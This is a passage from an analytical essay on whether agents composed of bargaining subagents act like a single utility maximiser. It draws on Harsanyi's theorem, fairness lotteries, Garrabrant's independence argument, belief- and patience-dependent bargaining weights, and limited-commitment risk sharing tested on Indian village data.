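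The theorem doesn't determine the weights. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes that it allows some members to count for more than others, and that Harsanyi got equal weights from a separate thought experiment, in which someone judges a society as if they had an equal chance of being any of its members. Subagents that bargain already know which member they are, so they have no such reason to accept equal weights. The theorem also requires the members to agree on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that the theorem does not extend from risk, where everyone can use the same probabilities, to uncertainty, where they may not.

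A bigger limitation for a composite agent is that the theorem assumes the whole has expected-utility preferences, which is what is in dispute. The argument with the ruler doesn't assume this, but it only finds weights that fit the plan chosen from one set of available plans. The same weights might not fit what the agent would have chosen from a different set.

### Deals that a weighted sum leaves open

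Richard Ngo argues that a weighted sum is a poor description of what subagents want from a merger. When two parts both want cake, an agent that maximises the weighted sum either gives one part all of it or is indifferent to who gets it. Ngo adds that this indifference is fragile, because if serving one part wastes a crumb less, that part gets everything. The two could toss a coin to decide who has priority, but an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a toss between two options to the better of the two.

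The pizza deal has the same difficulty when the friends start with mushroom only a quarter of the time. Their contract then has David give up his veto with probability 1/3, which gives him an average of 2.75 and John 1.5. This contract maximizes the weighted sum of their utilities only if David's weight is 2/3. At that weight anchovy and pepperoni tie, since both score 7/3. An arbiter that only maximized the weighted sum could just as well serve anchovy every night. John would then average 1, less than the 1.25 he gets with no contract.

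So an efficient deal always maximises some weighted sum, but other deals can tie with it, and maximising the sum may then select one of those instead. Ties occur where the boundary of the figure is straight, because the ruler then touches a whole edge at once.

Ngo's critics have two good replies. First, real preferences usually make the boundary curve, so each set of weights picks out a single point. If each part's utility were the square root of its number of slices, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would divide thirteen slices into nine and four, and a crumb's difference in the trade-off between the parts would hardly change that. Second, where the boundary is straight, the parts can first draw lots to decide which maximiser to become. In the pizza contract, the arbiter would act two times in three as though David's weight were above 2/3, and otherwise as though it were between 1/3 and 2/3. Either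 way, it has an ordinary utility function after the draw.

Ngo answers that these replies rely on an idealised bargain. The draw gives one side priority indefinitely, the loser will want to renege, and no part of the merged agent is responsible for looking after the loser in situations that nobody considered. This objection fails if enforcement is perfect and the parts considered every situation. Otherwise, it gives a part a serious reason to refuse the merger.

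### Tossing a coin only once

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a related objection to Harsanyi. Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate it in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* with two people, Robbie and Bobbie, who have equal claims to something that only one of them can have. Many people would rather toss a coin than give it to either one outright. But if it is equally good for Robbie or Bobbie to get it, the result is equally good whichever way the coin lands. On Harsanyi's assumptions, tossing the coin therefore can't be better than giving it to one of them outright.

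People who prefer the toss care about the chances as well as the results. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself. A planner who agrees will spread chances around, which they consider permissible but not required. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* finds that even very weak concerns of this kind conflict with the independence axiom, under which a toss between equally good options is no better than either option.

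With equal weights, the toss scores as well as any other available option, so a weighted sum does support it. But the planner strictly prefers the toss to options with the same score, and would give up a little to get it.

The preference also creates a puzzle about what to do after the toss. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, imagines a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing. Her son loses, reminds her that she said she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to his sister, and asks her to toss again. The mother replies that he has had his chance.

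It is a good reply, but it relies on the past. If the mother considered only what lay ahead, she would be in the same position as before the toss and would have the same reason to toss the coin again. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, point out a worse case, in which she slightly prefers giving the treat to her daughter over her son but still likes the toss best. If her son wins, a mother who looks only ahead will give the treat to her daughter anyway, so the toss gives him no chance of getting it.

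Machina's solution is that later preferences should take account of risks already borne. The son ran a fair risk and lost, and that remains true after the coin has landed. Critics had called agents of this kind inconsistent and open to exploitation. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports Machina's reply that the criticism assumes only what lies ahead can matter, a version of the principle such agents reject. Bradley and Stefánsson calculate that if the mother tosses again only when her son loses, his overall chance of winning rises to three quarters and his sister's falls to one quarter, so the second toss destroys the fairness of the first.

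They also consider a coin toss that carries a fee. A planner can give a good to one person outright, or pay a small fee and toss a coin to decide which of two others gets it. Before the toss, the planner may think that spreading the chances is worth the fee. Afterwards the chances have already been spread, and the planner could save the fee by giving the good to the first person after all. A planner who expected to reason like this would never toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that going back on the toss would take away a benefit that the two people in it have already received, so a planner who values fair chances has a reason to go through with it.

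An arbiter that honours a toss therefore needs a memory or a fixed instruction. One that recalculates from the present situation every time may toss again or ignore the result. On a mushroom night, an arbiter that considered only that night's chances would see that John was certain to lose and might try to make the chances more equal, which would undo the deal.

People often reopen such decisions. In the experiment described in *When Fairness Isn't Fair*, one household already holds ten red lottery tickets, and participants decide how to divide ten blue ones between it and a second household. Most give all the blue tickets to the second household. When they then learn that the winning ticket is blue, most want to divide the blue tickets equally. The paper also examined whether participants wanted to commit themselves and what they planned in advance, and the results strongly suggested that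 they did not see the change as a lapse. Human arbiters may therefore revise a fair draw deliberately, so parties who want the draw to be final should tell them.

### A couple who may move to California

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant uses fairness to argue against the independence axiom. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, the standard proof that rational agents maximise expected utility relies heavily on this axiom, so a good argument against the axiom would matter well beyond committees.

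In Garrabrant's example, Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80 percent chance of getting a job in California. He would like living there much more than in either city, and Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the job. If he doesn't, they will move to Atlanta, because Bob has already had a good chance of getting what he wants.

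The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" to "California if possible, otherwise Boston". This violates independence, since adding the same chance of California to both options shouldn't reverse their order. If the job falls through, the couple would still refuse to pay a penny to switch to Boston, because they still count the chance that Bob had, so nobody can exploit them this way.

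Suppose Bob's utilities are 0 for Atlanta, 0.5 for Boston and 1 for California, and Alice's are 0.3 for Atlanta and 0 for the other two.

| Policy | Bob expects | Alice expects |
|---|---|---|
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.9 | 0 |

Both policies are efficient. A weighted sum favours Atlanta over Boston if Alice's weight is above 5/8, and Boston if it is below. The couple's choice fits a weighted sum in either situation, but Alice's weight is higher when California was a possibility than when it wasn't, so the weights that fit one set of options fail to fit the other.

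That inconsistency can cost them money. Suppose they are equally likely to have only the two cities to choose from or to lose the California job, and they don't yet know which will happen. They will end up in Atlanta in the first case and Boston in the second unless they pay a penny to switch. Their preferences would lead them to pay in either case. But paying would leave their overall chance of living in each city unchanged.

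*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends independence with an argument about sequences of choices. But *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that such arguments can't show that an agent is irrational if it values certain prospects for their own sake. Alice and Bob could likewise say that being fair in each situation is worth a penny to them.

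But Garrabrant's own reasoning seems to support the opposite conclusion. He thinks the couple should follow the policy they would have adopted before they learned anything. At that point they don't know whether California will ever come up, so they should choose one policy for both situations. An efficient policy maximises a single weighted sum, and they can still use fairness to settle ties. His example is therefore a strong objection to an arbiter that applies fairness separately to each new problem, but a weaker one to an arbiter that carries out one agreement made at the start.

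### Enforcing terms without a goal

So far, the claim is only about how an arbiter behaves, and two arbiters that behave the same way can work quite differently.

A court enforces a contract by reading its terms and applying them. It doesn't need to rank the possible outcomes or know what either party wants. If John and David had signed an agreement to use their vetoes every night, a court could enforce it just as well as an agreement to give them up. When an enforced deal is efficient, it is because the parties chose efficient terms.

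Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give an example of a mediator that does even less. Two companies must each choose a format for their AI agents to negotiate in. One prefers ordinary language and the other a structured format. If they choose the same format, the company that prefers it gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they choose differently, each loses 2. When both randomise independently with the equilibrium probabilities, they often choose different formats, and each averages only 11/12.

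The mediator tosses a fair coin and recommends the same format to both companies. Each company then averages 4, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation while the other follows it. The total is always 8, the highest possible, so the three together behave as if they were maximising the sum of the companies' payoffs, although the mediator needs only a coin. The mediator works only when each party already wants to follow its advice, so it can't do what John and David's arbiter must do.

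For many purposes, it is enough that the whole behaves as if it had a single utility function. Only behaviour matters when we ask whether the parts are missing gains, whether an outsider could drain their resources through a series of trades, or what the whole will do in a case that the deal covers. Someone who knows that the pizzeria will always swap can treat it as an agent that likes pepperoni best, then anchovy, then mushroom, and will always predict its choices among these three pizzas correctly.

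The description fails when something happens that the deal didn't anticipate. After David develops his allergy to anchovy, the pizzeria keeps serving it as instructed. An agent that cared about the friends' weighted utilities would stop, since with equal weights mushroom now scores 1.5 and anchovy 0.5. It might also look for opportunities nobody had mentioned, for example by ringing another pizzeria to ask about sausage. The instructions give the pizzeria no reason to do so.

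So we can't infer from an enforced deal that the composite agent will pursue a goal in new situations. For that, it would need an arbiter that represents the subagents' utilities and acts on them, or a deal that already covers every situation. Ngo makes a similar point about decision procedures in general. The subagents may have goals and beliefs, but a procedure that only turns their inputs into a decision has none, so its behaviour is harder to summarise.

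### How much can go into an outcome

A defender of the claim can answer many of these objections by describing the outcomes more fully. Nate Soares did this when he suggested that a market without consistent preferences over total amounts of goods might still have consistent preferences over who holds what. Machina's mother breaks no axiom if "her daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" counts as a different outcome from "her daughter gets the treat because her mother chose her". For Alice and Bob, living in Atlanta after Bob had a chance of the California job could count as a different outcome from living there when he never had one.

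Taken too far, this makes the claim empty. If an outcome could include everything that has happened, including which options the agent turned down, we could give a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, and any behaviour would maximise utility. John and David would have had a utility function while they were still using their vetoes, because "mushroom, having started with mushroom" would rank above "anchovy, having started with mushroom". The contract would make no difference to whether they were one agent.

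One reasonable limit is to distinguish two outcomes only if some subagent cares about the difference. Soares's description meets this limit because Alice, one of the traders, cares whether she or Bob has the peppers. Without a contract, the two traders reject a pair of trades that would together leave Alice with two more peppers and Bob no worse off. An agent that maximised any sum of their utilities with positive weights would accept the pair, so without an agreement no such sum describes the traders, even when outcomes specify who holds what.

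The mother's case is less clear. If her son minds losing less when the toss was fair, then the fairness of the toss is part of his utility, and a weighted sum can include it. But if each child wants only the treat and doesn't care how she decides, both are indifferent between the daughter getting it after a toss and the daughter getting it outright, while their mother prefers the toss. She can have a utility function over outcomes that include how she decided. But that function includes a goal of her own, so it breaks Harsanyi's rule that the whole must be indifferent when all its members are, and it isn't a weighted sum of her children's utilities.

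The same test applies to an arbiter inside a composite agent. If the arbiter values fairness and no subagent does, we can still describe the whole as a single agent, but not as just a combination of its subagents. If the subagents value fairness themselves, the arbiter adds nothing to that combination.

We should also fix the description of the outcomes before looking at the choices, because if someone redescribes the outcomes after every surprise, no observation could count against the claim. If we distinguish pizzas only by topping, the claim predicts that an agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom won't both refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy and refuse to swap anchovy for pepperoni. The friends refused both swaps before they signed, so the claim became true of them only afterwards.

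### Who would hand over the power

The parts might refuse to merge into one maximiser even if merging would be efficient. A commenter on the 2025 post in which Ngo set out these objections defended the standard view, arguing that two merging agents should want a result that can't be improved for both, since otherwise they would choose a better merger. The mergers that achieve this maximise some weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with a coin toss beforehand where the boundary of possible outcomes is straight. The agents would have to bargain over the weights, but both stand to gain.

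Ngo replied with the example of a marriage. If each partner is responsible for some of the decisions, and they can't always talk first, some of their decisions will clash. It would be more efficient to put one partner in charge of everything, on condition that they give proper weight to the other's interests. But the other partner would object, because someone with all the power has little reason to keep taking anyone else into account. Each partner will therefore want to keep some power, even if that wastes some effort. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiencies of democratic competition for much the same reason.

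Suppose a couple would get 5 each if they coordinated fully and 4 each if they divided up their decisions. If one partner takes charge after promising to coordinate and then breaks the promise, that partner gets 9 and the other gets 1. The partner without power should agree to this arrangement only if the chance that the promise will be kept is at least 75 percent. Otherwise, it is better to divide the decisions, which gives each partner 1 less than full coordination would but doesn't require either to trust the other.

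This shows that the efficient point may be out of reach for agents that can merge only in ways that leave one of them in control, but it doesn't refute the geometry. The commenter assumes that the agents can build any merged agent they like, while Ngo assumes that they have to build it out of themselves. Joint construction, in which both agents watch a shared successor being built, would narrow this gap if they could understand what they were building.

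An outside arbiter could also narrow it. The pizzeria doesn't care which topping the friends eat, so neither friend has to trust the other with any power. But the friends can trust the pizzeria partly because it only follows instructions. An arbiter would need discretion to deal with David's allergy or a topping nobody has tried, and it could misuse that discretion. The more an arbiter resembles an agent with its own utility function, the more reason the parts have to worry about who controls it.

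The parts may also have trouble telling the arbiter what they want. Ngo accepts that agents merge more easily when their goals are simple and visible. Companies can combine partly because they can state their goal as shareholder value, and royal marriages could unite kingdoms because the bargain treated the interests of the royal families as those of their countries. A part with a complicated goal may have to submit a simplified version. The arbiter's decisions will then be efficient for the simplified goals but may not be for the real ones.

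### When the claim is true

An arbiter behaves like an agent with one utility function, made up of the parts' own, under four conditions:

- The parts make one efficient agreement at the start, before any of them knows who will have to give way, and it covers every choice they will face.
- They can use lotteries, and the arbiter treats each draw as final.
- The outcomes differ only in ways that at least one part cares about.
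- The parts share the same beliefs and the same patience, and none of them can escape enforcement.

John and David meet all of these conditions for an evening with two possible swaps and a pizzeria that ignores their vetoes. Their committee then acts like a single agent, even though the pizzeria has no preference about toppings. For a mind or a firm that keeps meeting new situations, the agreement can't cover every choice. The arbiter must therefore also be able to work out what the agreed weights imply in unforeseen cases, and must keep using those weights when it could do otherwise. Even a reliable arbiter fails this condition if it only enforces the written terms.

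## Bargaining weights that move over time

Parts that differ in their beliefs or patience, or that can escape enforcement, can still agree on a good deal, but the weight it gives each part will usually change over time.

### When the parts disagree about the world

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

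A robot that maximises a sum of the two people's utilities with fixed weights can't carry out this bet on the cake's colour. The sum is highest when the robot halves the cake, unless one person's weight is at least twice the other's. If it is more than twice, that person gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

To carry out the bet, the robot has to change the weights when it sees the cake. Before then, an efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. Alice's expected utility is 0.9 times her utility if the cake is red plus 0.1 times her utility if it is green, and for Bob the probabilities are reversed. The robot can choose separately for each colour, so when the cake is red, it should multiply Alice's starting weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, then maximise the new weighted sum of their utilities.

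In general, the deal multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to whatever has happened. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence. If two parties start with equal weights and gave chances of 0.8 and 0.2 to an event that occurs, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. After a second such event, they are about 0.94 and 0.06. A party that was certain the event wouldn't happen loses its weight permanently.

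This changes the efficient pizza deal. Suppose again that John expects to start with mushroom in four rounds out of five, while David expects it in one out of five. If their weights are equal before the round, John's rises to 0.8 on a mushroom night. Keeping the mushroom pizza then scores 1.8 and swapping it for anchovy scores 1.4, so the arbiter lets John keep it. On an anchovy night David has the weight of 0.8 and the arbiter lets him keep the anchovy, so the efficient deal gives the same outcomes as the vetoes did.

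This is why no contract could satisfy both friends when they held these beliefs and had no money to bet with. If a committee keeps using its vetoes, its members may just disagree about the world. They could still be making a mistake. If the two pizzas are in fact equally likely, each friend loses half a unit a round compared with always swapping, but neither will believe this until he changes his mind about the chances.

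There is still something like a single utility function here. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy is always the best policy for one imaginary agent, which is unsure whether Alice's account of the world is right and it should serve Alice, or Bob's is right and it should serve Bob. The starting weights are its initial probabilities for the two cases. This agent maximises one fixed quantity throughout, but it ties its values to its beliefs, so evidence for Alice's view of the world also makes it care more about Alice. Someone who began observing it halfway through would see its goals drift. It also treats identical divisions of a cake differently depending on a colour that neither Alice nor Bob cares about, so it has no utility function over the cake alone.

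The weights shift this way even under perfect enforcement, and the deal needs that enforcement because Bob knows he will get nothing once he has seen a red cake. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. They also assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Parts of one mind share most of their evidence, so they may have large disagreements less often than strangers do, though a hopeful part and a fearful part could read the same evidence differently for years.

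### When some parts are more patient

Suppose two parts agree about the world but have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. They choose together between 10 units of utility each in one round and 13 each in the round after. The patient part always prefers to wait, since 13 × 0.9 is 11.7, which is more than 10, but the impatient part never does, since 13 × 0.5 is only 6.5. If the arbiter gives them equal weights, its choice depends on how far away the rewards are.

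| Rounds until the 10 is due | Average value of the 10 | Average value of the 13 | Arbiter prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 6.89 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.55 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 2.04 | 13 |

Ten rounds ahead, the impatient part values either reward at almost nothing, so the patient part in effect decides alone. As the date approaches, the impatient part begins to care, and with one round to go it changes the joint decision, though neither part has changed which reward it prefers.

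Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) shows that weighted sums behave like this whenever at least two members with positive weight have different discount factors. If a group's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reward *t* rounds away counts in the sum as its size divided by 1 + *t*. This is the hyperbolic formula that Ainslie uses to explain weakness of will. A person could therefore discount hyperbolically even if each of their motives discounted at a constant rate.

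Jackson and Yariv also prove that the problem extends beyond sums. Suppose a rule for combining utilities respects every unanimous preference, and its ranking of two plans doesn't change when both are delayed by the same amount. If the members' discount factors differ, the rule must copy the preferences of a single member.

Such reversals can cost the parts fees that their vetoes would have spared them. Suppose the arbiter holds a claim to the 10, due in ten rounds. It will pay a small fee to exchange this for the 13 a round later, and when the 10 falls due it will pay another small fee to change back. Both parts then have what they started with, minus two fees. A veto committee would have refused the first exchange, because the impatient part never wants to wait, so replacing vetoes with a weighted sum has made the whole easier to exploit.

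Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the group can keep to its plans if it lets the weights change over time. Jackson and Yariv's condition requires both that a plan which is best today still be best tomorrow and that the group judge the future in the same way at every date. A single person with a constant discount factor meets both requirements, but a group whose members differ in patience can meet only one.

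To keep to its plan, the group must multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every round, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Starting from equal weights, the patient member's weight is 0.64 after one round and more than 0.99 after ten. The arbiter therefore waits for the 13 when the 10 falls due, as it originally planned. If it resets the weights to equal and maximises the sum again, it takes the 10.

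Millner and Heal defend keeping the plan with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ten years later, the impatient Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner who gave the twins equal weights again at that point would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already had the benefit of spending early.

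The composite agent still has a single utility function, but that function depends on the date the deal began. Millner and Heal show that the moving weights are equivalent to fixed weights on everything the members receive from that date onward, discounted back to it. An observer who knew the members' utilities and original weights, but not the starting date, could not predict what the arbiter would do.

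Under this arrangement, the impatient part loses 3.5 by waiting when the 10 falls due, but ten rounds earlier it discounted that loss to only about 0.003. It will therefore give up its distant interests for little in return, and will have a strong reason to renegotiate when the time comes.

The evidence on how real groups behave is mixed. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent. But Millner and Heal point out that the planners made single choices between fixed schedules of payments. The experiment shows that they judged near and distant choices differently, but not whether they would abandon a plan once it was under way. A study of household spending by Adams and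 colleagues comes closer to testing this. According to Millner and Heal, its data reject fixed weights with a common discount factor, but give considerable support to weights that change in the way needed to keep a plan.

Millner and Heal expect fixed weights to better describe successive groups, such as generations of citizens deciding how much oil to extract. Each generation weighs the opinions of those alive at the time, and its predecessors can't object.

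### When a part can walk away

So far the parts have had an enforcer. Without one, a deal has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each part must do at least as well by keeping it as by breaking it, whatever has happened that round. Economists call this limited commitment and have studied it mostly in settings where people insure each other against bad luck.

Suppose that each round one of two parties, chosen with equal probability, receives 1.5 units of food and the other receives 0.5, and that neither can store any. Each party's utility is the natural logarithm of the amount it eats, so extra food matters more to a party that has little. If they share equally, each eats 1 unit and gets a utility of 0. If they never share, each gets an average utility of (ln 1.5 + ln 0.5)/2, which is −0.144. Equal sharing therefore raises each party's average utility by 0.144 a round.

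The party that receives 1.5 loses ln 1.5, or 0.405, by giving up half a unit. If refusing would permanently end all sharing, equal sharing holds when 0.144*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 0.405, where *d* is the discount factor. By the same calculation as for the pizza deal, *d* must be at least about 0.74. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, shows that if any fixed split can hold, the equal split can, so no fixed split holds below that threshold.

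The pizza deal collapsed below its threshold because John either gave way or didn't. Food is divisible, so the parties can share less instead of giving up. Let the lucky party keep *c* and the other get 2 − *c*. The lucky party stays if

ln *c* + *d*/(1 − *d*) × [ln *c* + ln(2 − *c*)]/2 ≥ ln 1.5 + *d*/(1 − *d*) × [ln 1.5 + ln 0.5]/2.

The left side is the value of honouring the deal, and the right side is the value of keeping all 1.5 and never sharing again. The best stable deal uses the smallest *c* of at least 1 that satisfies the condition. When *d* is 0.7, the right side is about 0.07 and the smallest *c* is about 1.08.

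We can find where sharing stops altogether by considering a tiny transfer from the lucky party to the other. Per unit, the transfer is worth 1/1.5, or 2/3, to someone with 1.5, and 1/0.5, or 2, to someone with 0.5. The giver therefore loses 2/3 now. In each later round, a party is equally likely to give or receive, so it gains (2 − 2/3)/2, which is also 2/3, on average. The future gain outweighs the present loss only if *d*/(1 − *d*) is greater than 1, so *d* must be above 1/2 for any sharing to happen.

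| Discount factor | Lucky party eats | Unlucky party eats | Weight of the lucky party | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | None |
| 0.6 | 1.29 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 69 percent |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 98 percent |
| 0.74 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | All |

The table gives the weights at which maximizing the weighted sum of the parties' utilities would produce each division. With logarithmic utility, a party with weight *w* gets 2*w* of the 2 units. At a discount factor of 0.7, the weight of 0.54 therefore moves to whichever party has just drawn more.

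*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) gives the general rule. For each possible pair of incomes, there is a range of weights at which both parties will stay. If last round's weights lie within the range, they don't change. Otherwise they move just far enough to keep the party that would have left.

Under this rule, the current weights can depend on what happened in earlier years. In one of Ligon and colleagues' examples, each of two households has a one in ten chance of losing half its income in any year. For discount factors between about 0.94 and 0.96, when only one household has a bad year, it receives help and then hands over a little in each ordinary year afterwards, as if repaying a loan. The payments continue until there is another year in which only one household does badly. The weights then depend only on which household needs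 help now, regardless of any earlier debt.

How long the first bargain affects the weights depends on how patient the parties are. In *Implications of efficient risk sharing without commitment* (1996), Kocherlakota shows that sufficiently patient parties end up sharing fully. Suppose that in the food example the discount factor is 0.8 and one party's first bargain gives it only 0.8 units a round. The first time it draws 1.5, it can insist on about 0.97, and the weights never move again. If the parties are less patient, the weights never settle, and the first bargain eventually stops mattering.

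An arbiter that follows such a deal has to remember the current weights. Normally, someone carrying out the best plan can forget the past and recalculate from the present situation, a principle economists express in the Bellman equation. Marcet and Marimon (2019) show in *Recursive Contracts* that this fails for a broad class of problems in which today's choice has to respect promises about the future. They restore a step-by-step method by adding a variable that summarises past commitments. In the food example, an arbiter that forgot the weights and went back to equal ones would ask the lucky party for half a unit, and at a discount factor of 0.7 that party would leave.

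A single utility function describes the whole less well here than in the other two cases. Before the first draw, the deal still maximises a fixed weighted sum of the parts' utilities, but only among deals that no part would leave. That set of deals depends on how patient the parts are and what each could get alone. To predict what the whole will do, an observer must therefore know the parts' fallbacks as well as their utilities.

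As in the pizza deal, a better fallback makes leaving more tempting, and here it can leave every part worse off. Suppose a rule takes 0.1 from whoever draws 1.5 and gives it to the other, with or without a deal. Without a deal, this helps both on average. But at a discount factor of 0.7, the best stable deal now gives the lucky party 1.20 and the unlucky one 0.80, so both face more risk than before. Ligon and colleagues cite work by Attanasio and Ríos-Rull in which public insurance can crowd out private sharing in the same way. A constitution that guarantees each part of an agent a minimum could have this effect if the parts also rely on favours that nobody enforces.

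The parts of a mind can't leave and take their food with them, but a part that controls the person's evening can refuse to share that time. Dixit, Grossman and Gul's model of political compromise may be a closer comparison. Ligon and colleagues show that it is a special case of their own model. In it, power to divide a fixed pie passes at random between two parties, and the party in power gives the other a share because it expects to lose power later. If control of a person's attention passes between motives in this way, the person's priorities will follow whichever motive has recently been strong, even though each motive's goals stay the same.

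### Insurance in three Indian villages

Ligon and colleagues tested the model on six years of data from 106 households in the villages of Aurepalle, Shirapur and Kanzara in southern India. If the households shared all their risks, a change in one household's share of village income would not affect its share of consumption, whereas the two would move together if they shared nothing. In the data, consumption shares moved with income shares, but less than they would have without any sharing.

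| | Aurepalle | Shirapur | Kanzara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual response of consumption to income | 28% | 12% | 13% |
| Response predicted by limited commitment | 12.5% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Correlation of actual consumption with predictions of: | | | |
| No sharing | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Full sharing | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Limited commitment, weights without memory | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Limited commitment, weights with memory | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

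The model predicts the average response closely in two villages, but less than half of it in Aurepalle. It predicts household consumption better than either extreme does. The evidence that the weights depend on their past values is weaker, because a version in which they return to their starting values whenever possible has almost the same correlations.

The two sets of predictions also come from different estimates. When Ligon and colleagues fitted the model to changes in consumption, it matched the responses in the table but predicted more inequality than the villages had. Fitting it to levels of consumption instead produced the correlations in the table but almost no response to income. One possible reason no single set of estimates produced both the responses and the correlations is that the tested model leaves out saving, even though recorded income in Aurepalle and Kanzara was often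 about twice recorded consumption.

Later work suggests that the village may be the wrong unit. In a large group, a lucky household can demand a bigger share while each of the others gives up only a little. *Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited* finds that the model then predicts a stronger response to gains in income than to losses, which the data don't show. In small groups the two responses are equal, and the paper argues that people form insurance groups much smaller than a village. Villagers may also have some outside enforcement. Dubois, Jullien and Magnac (2008), in *Formal and Informal Risk Sharing in LDCs*, model households that combine formal but incomplete contracts with informal agreements, so only some of their promises depend on the threat of leaving.
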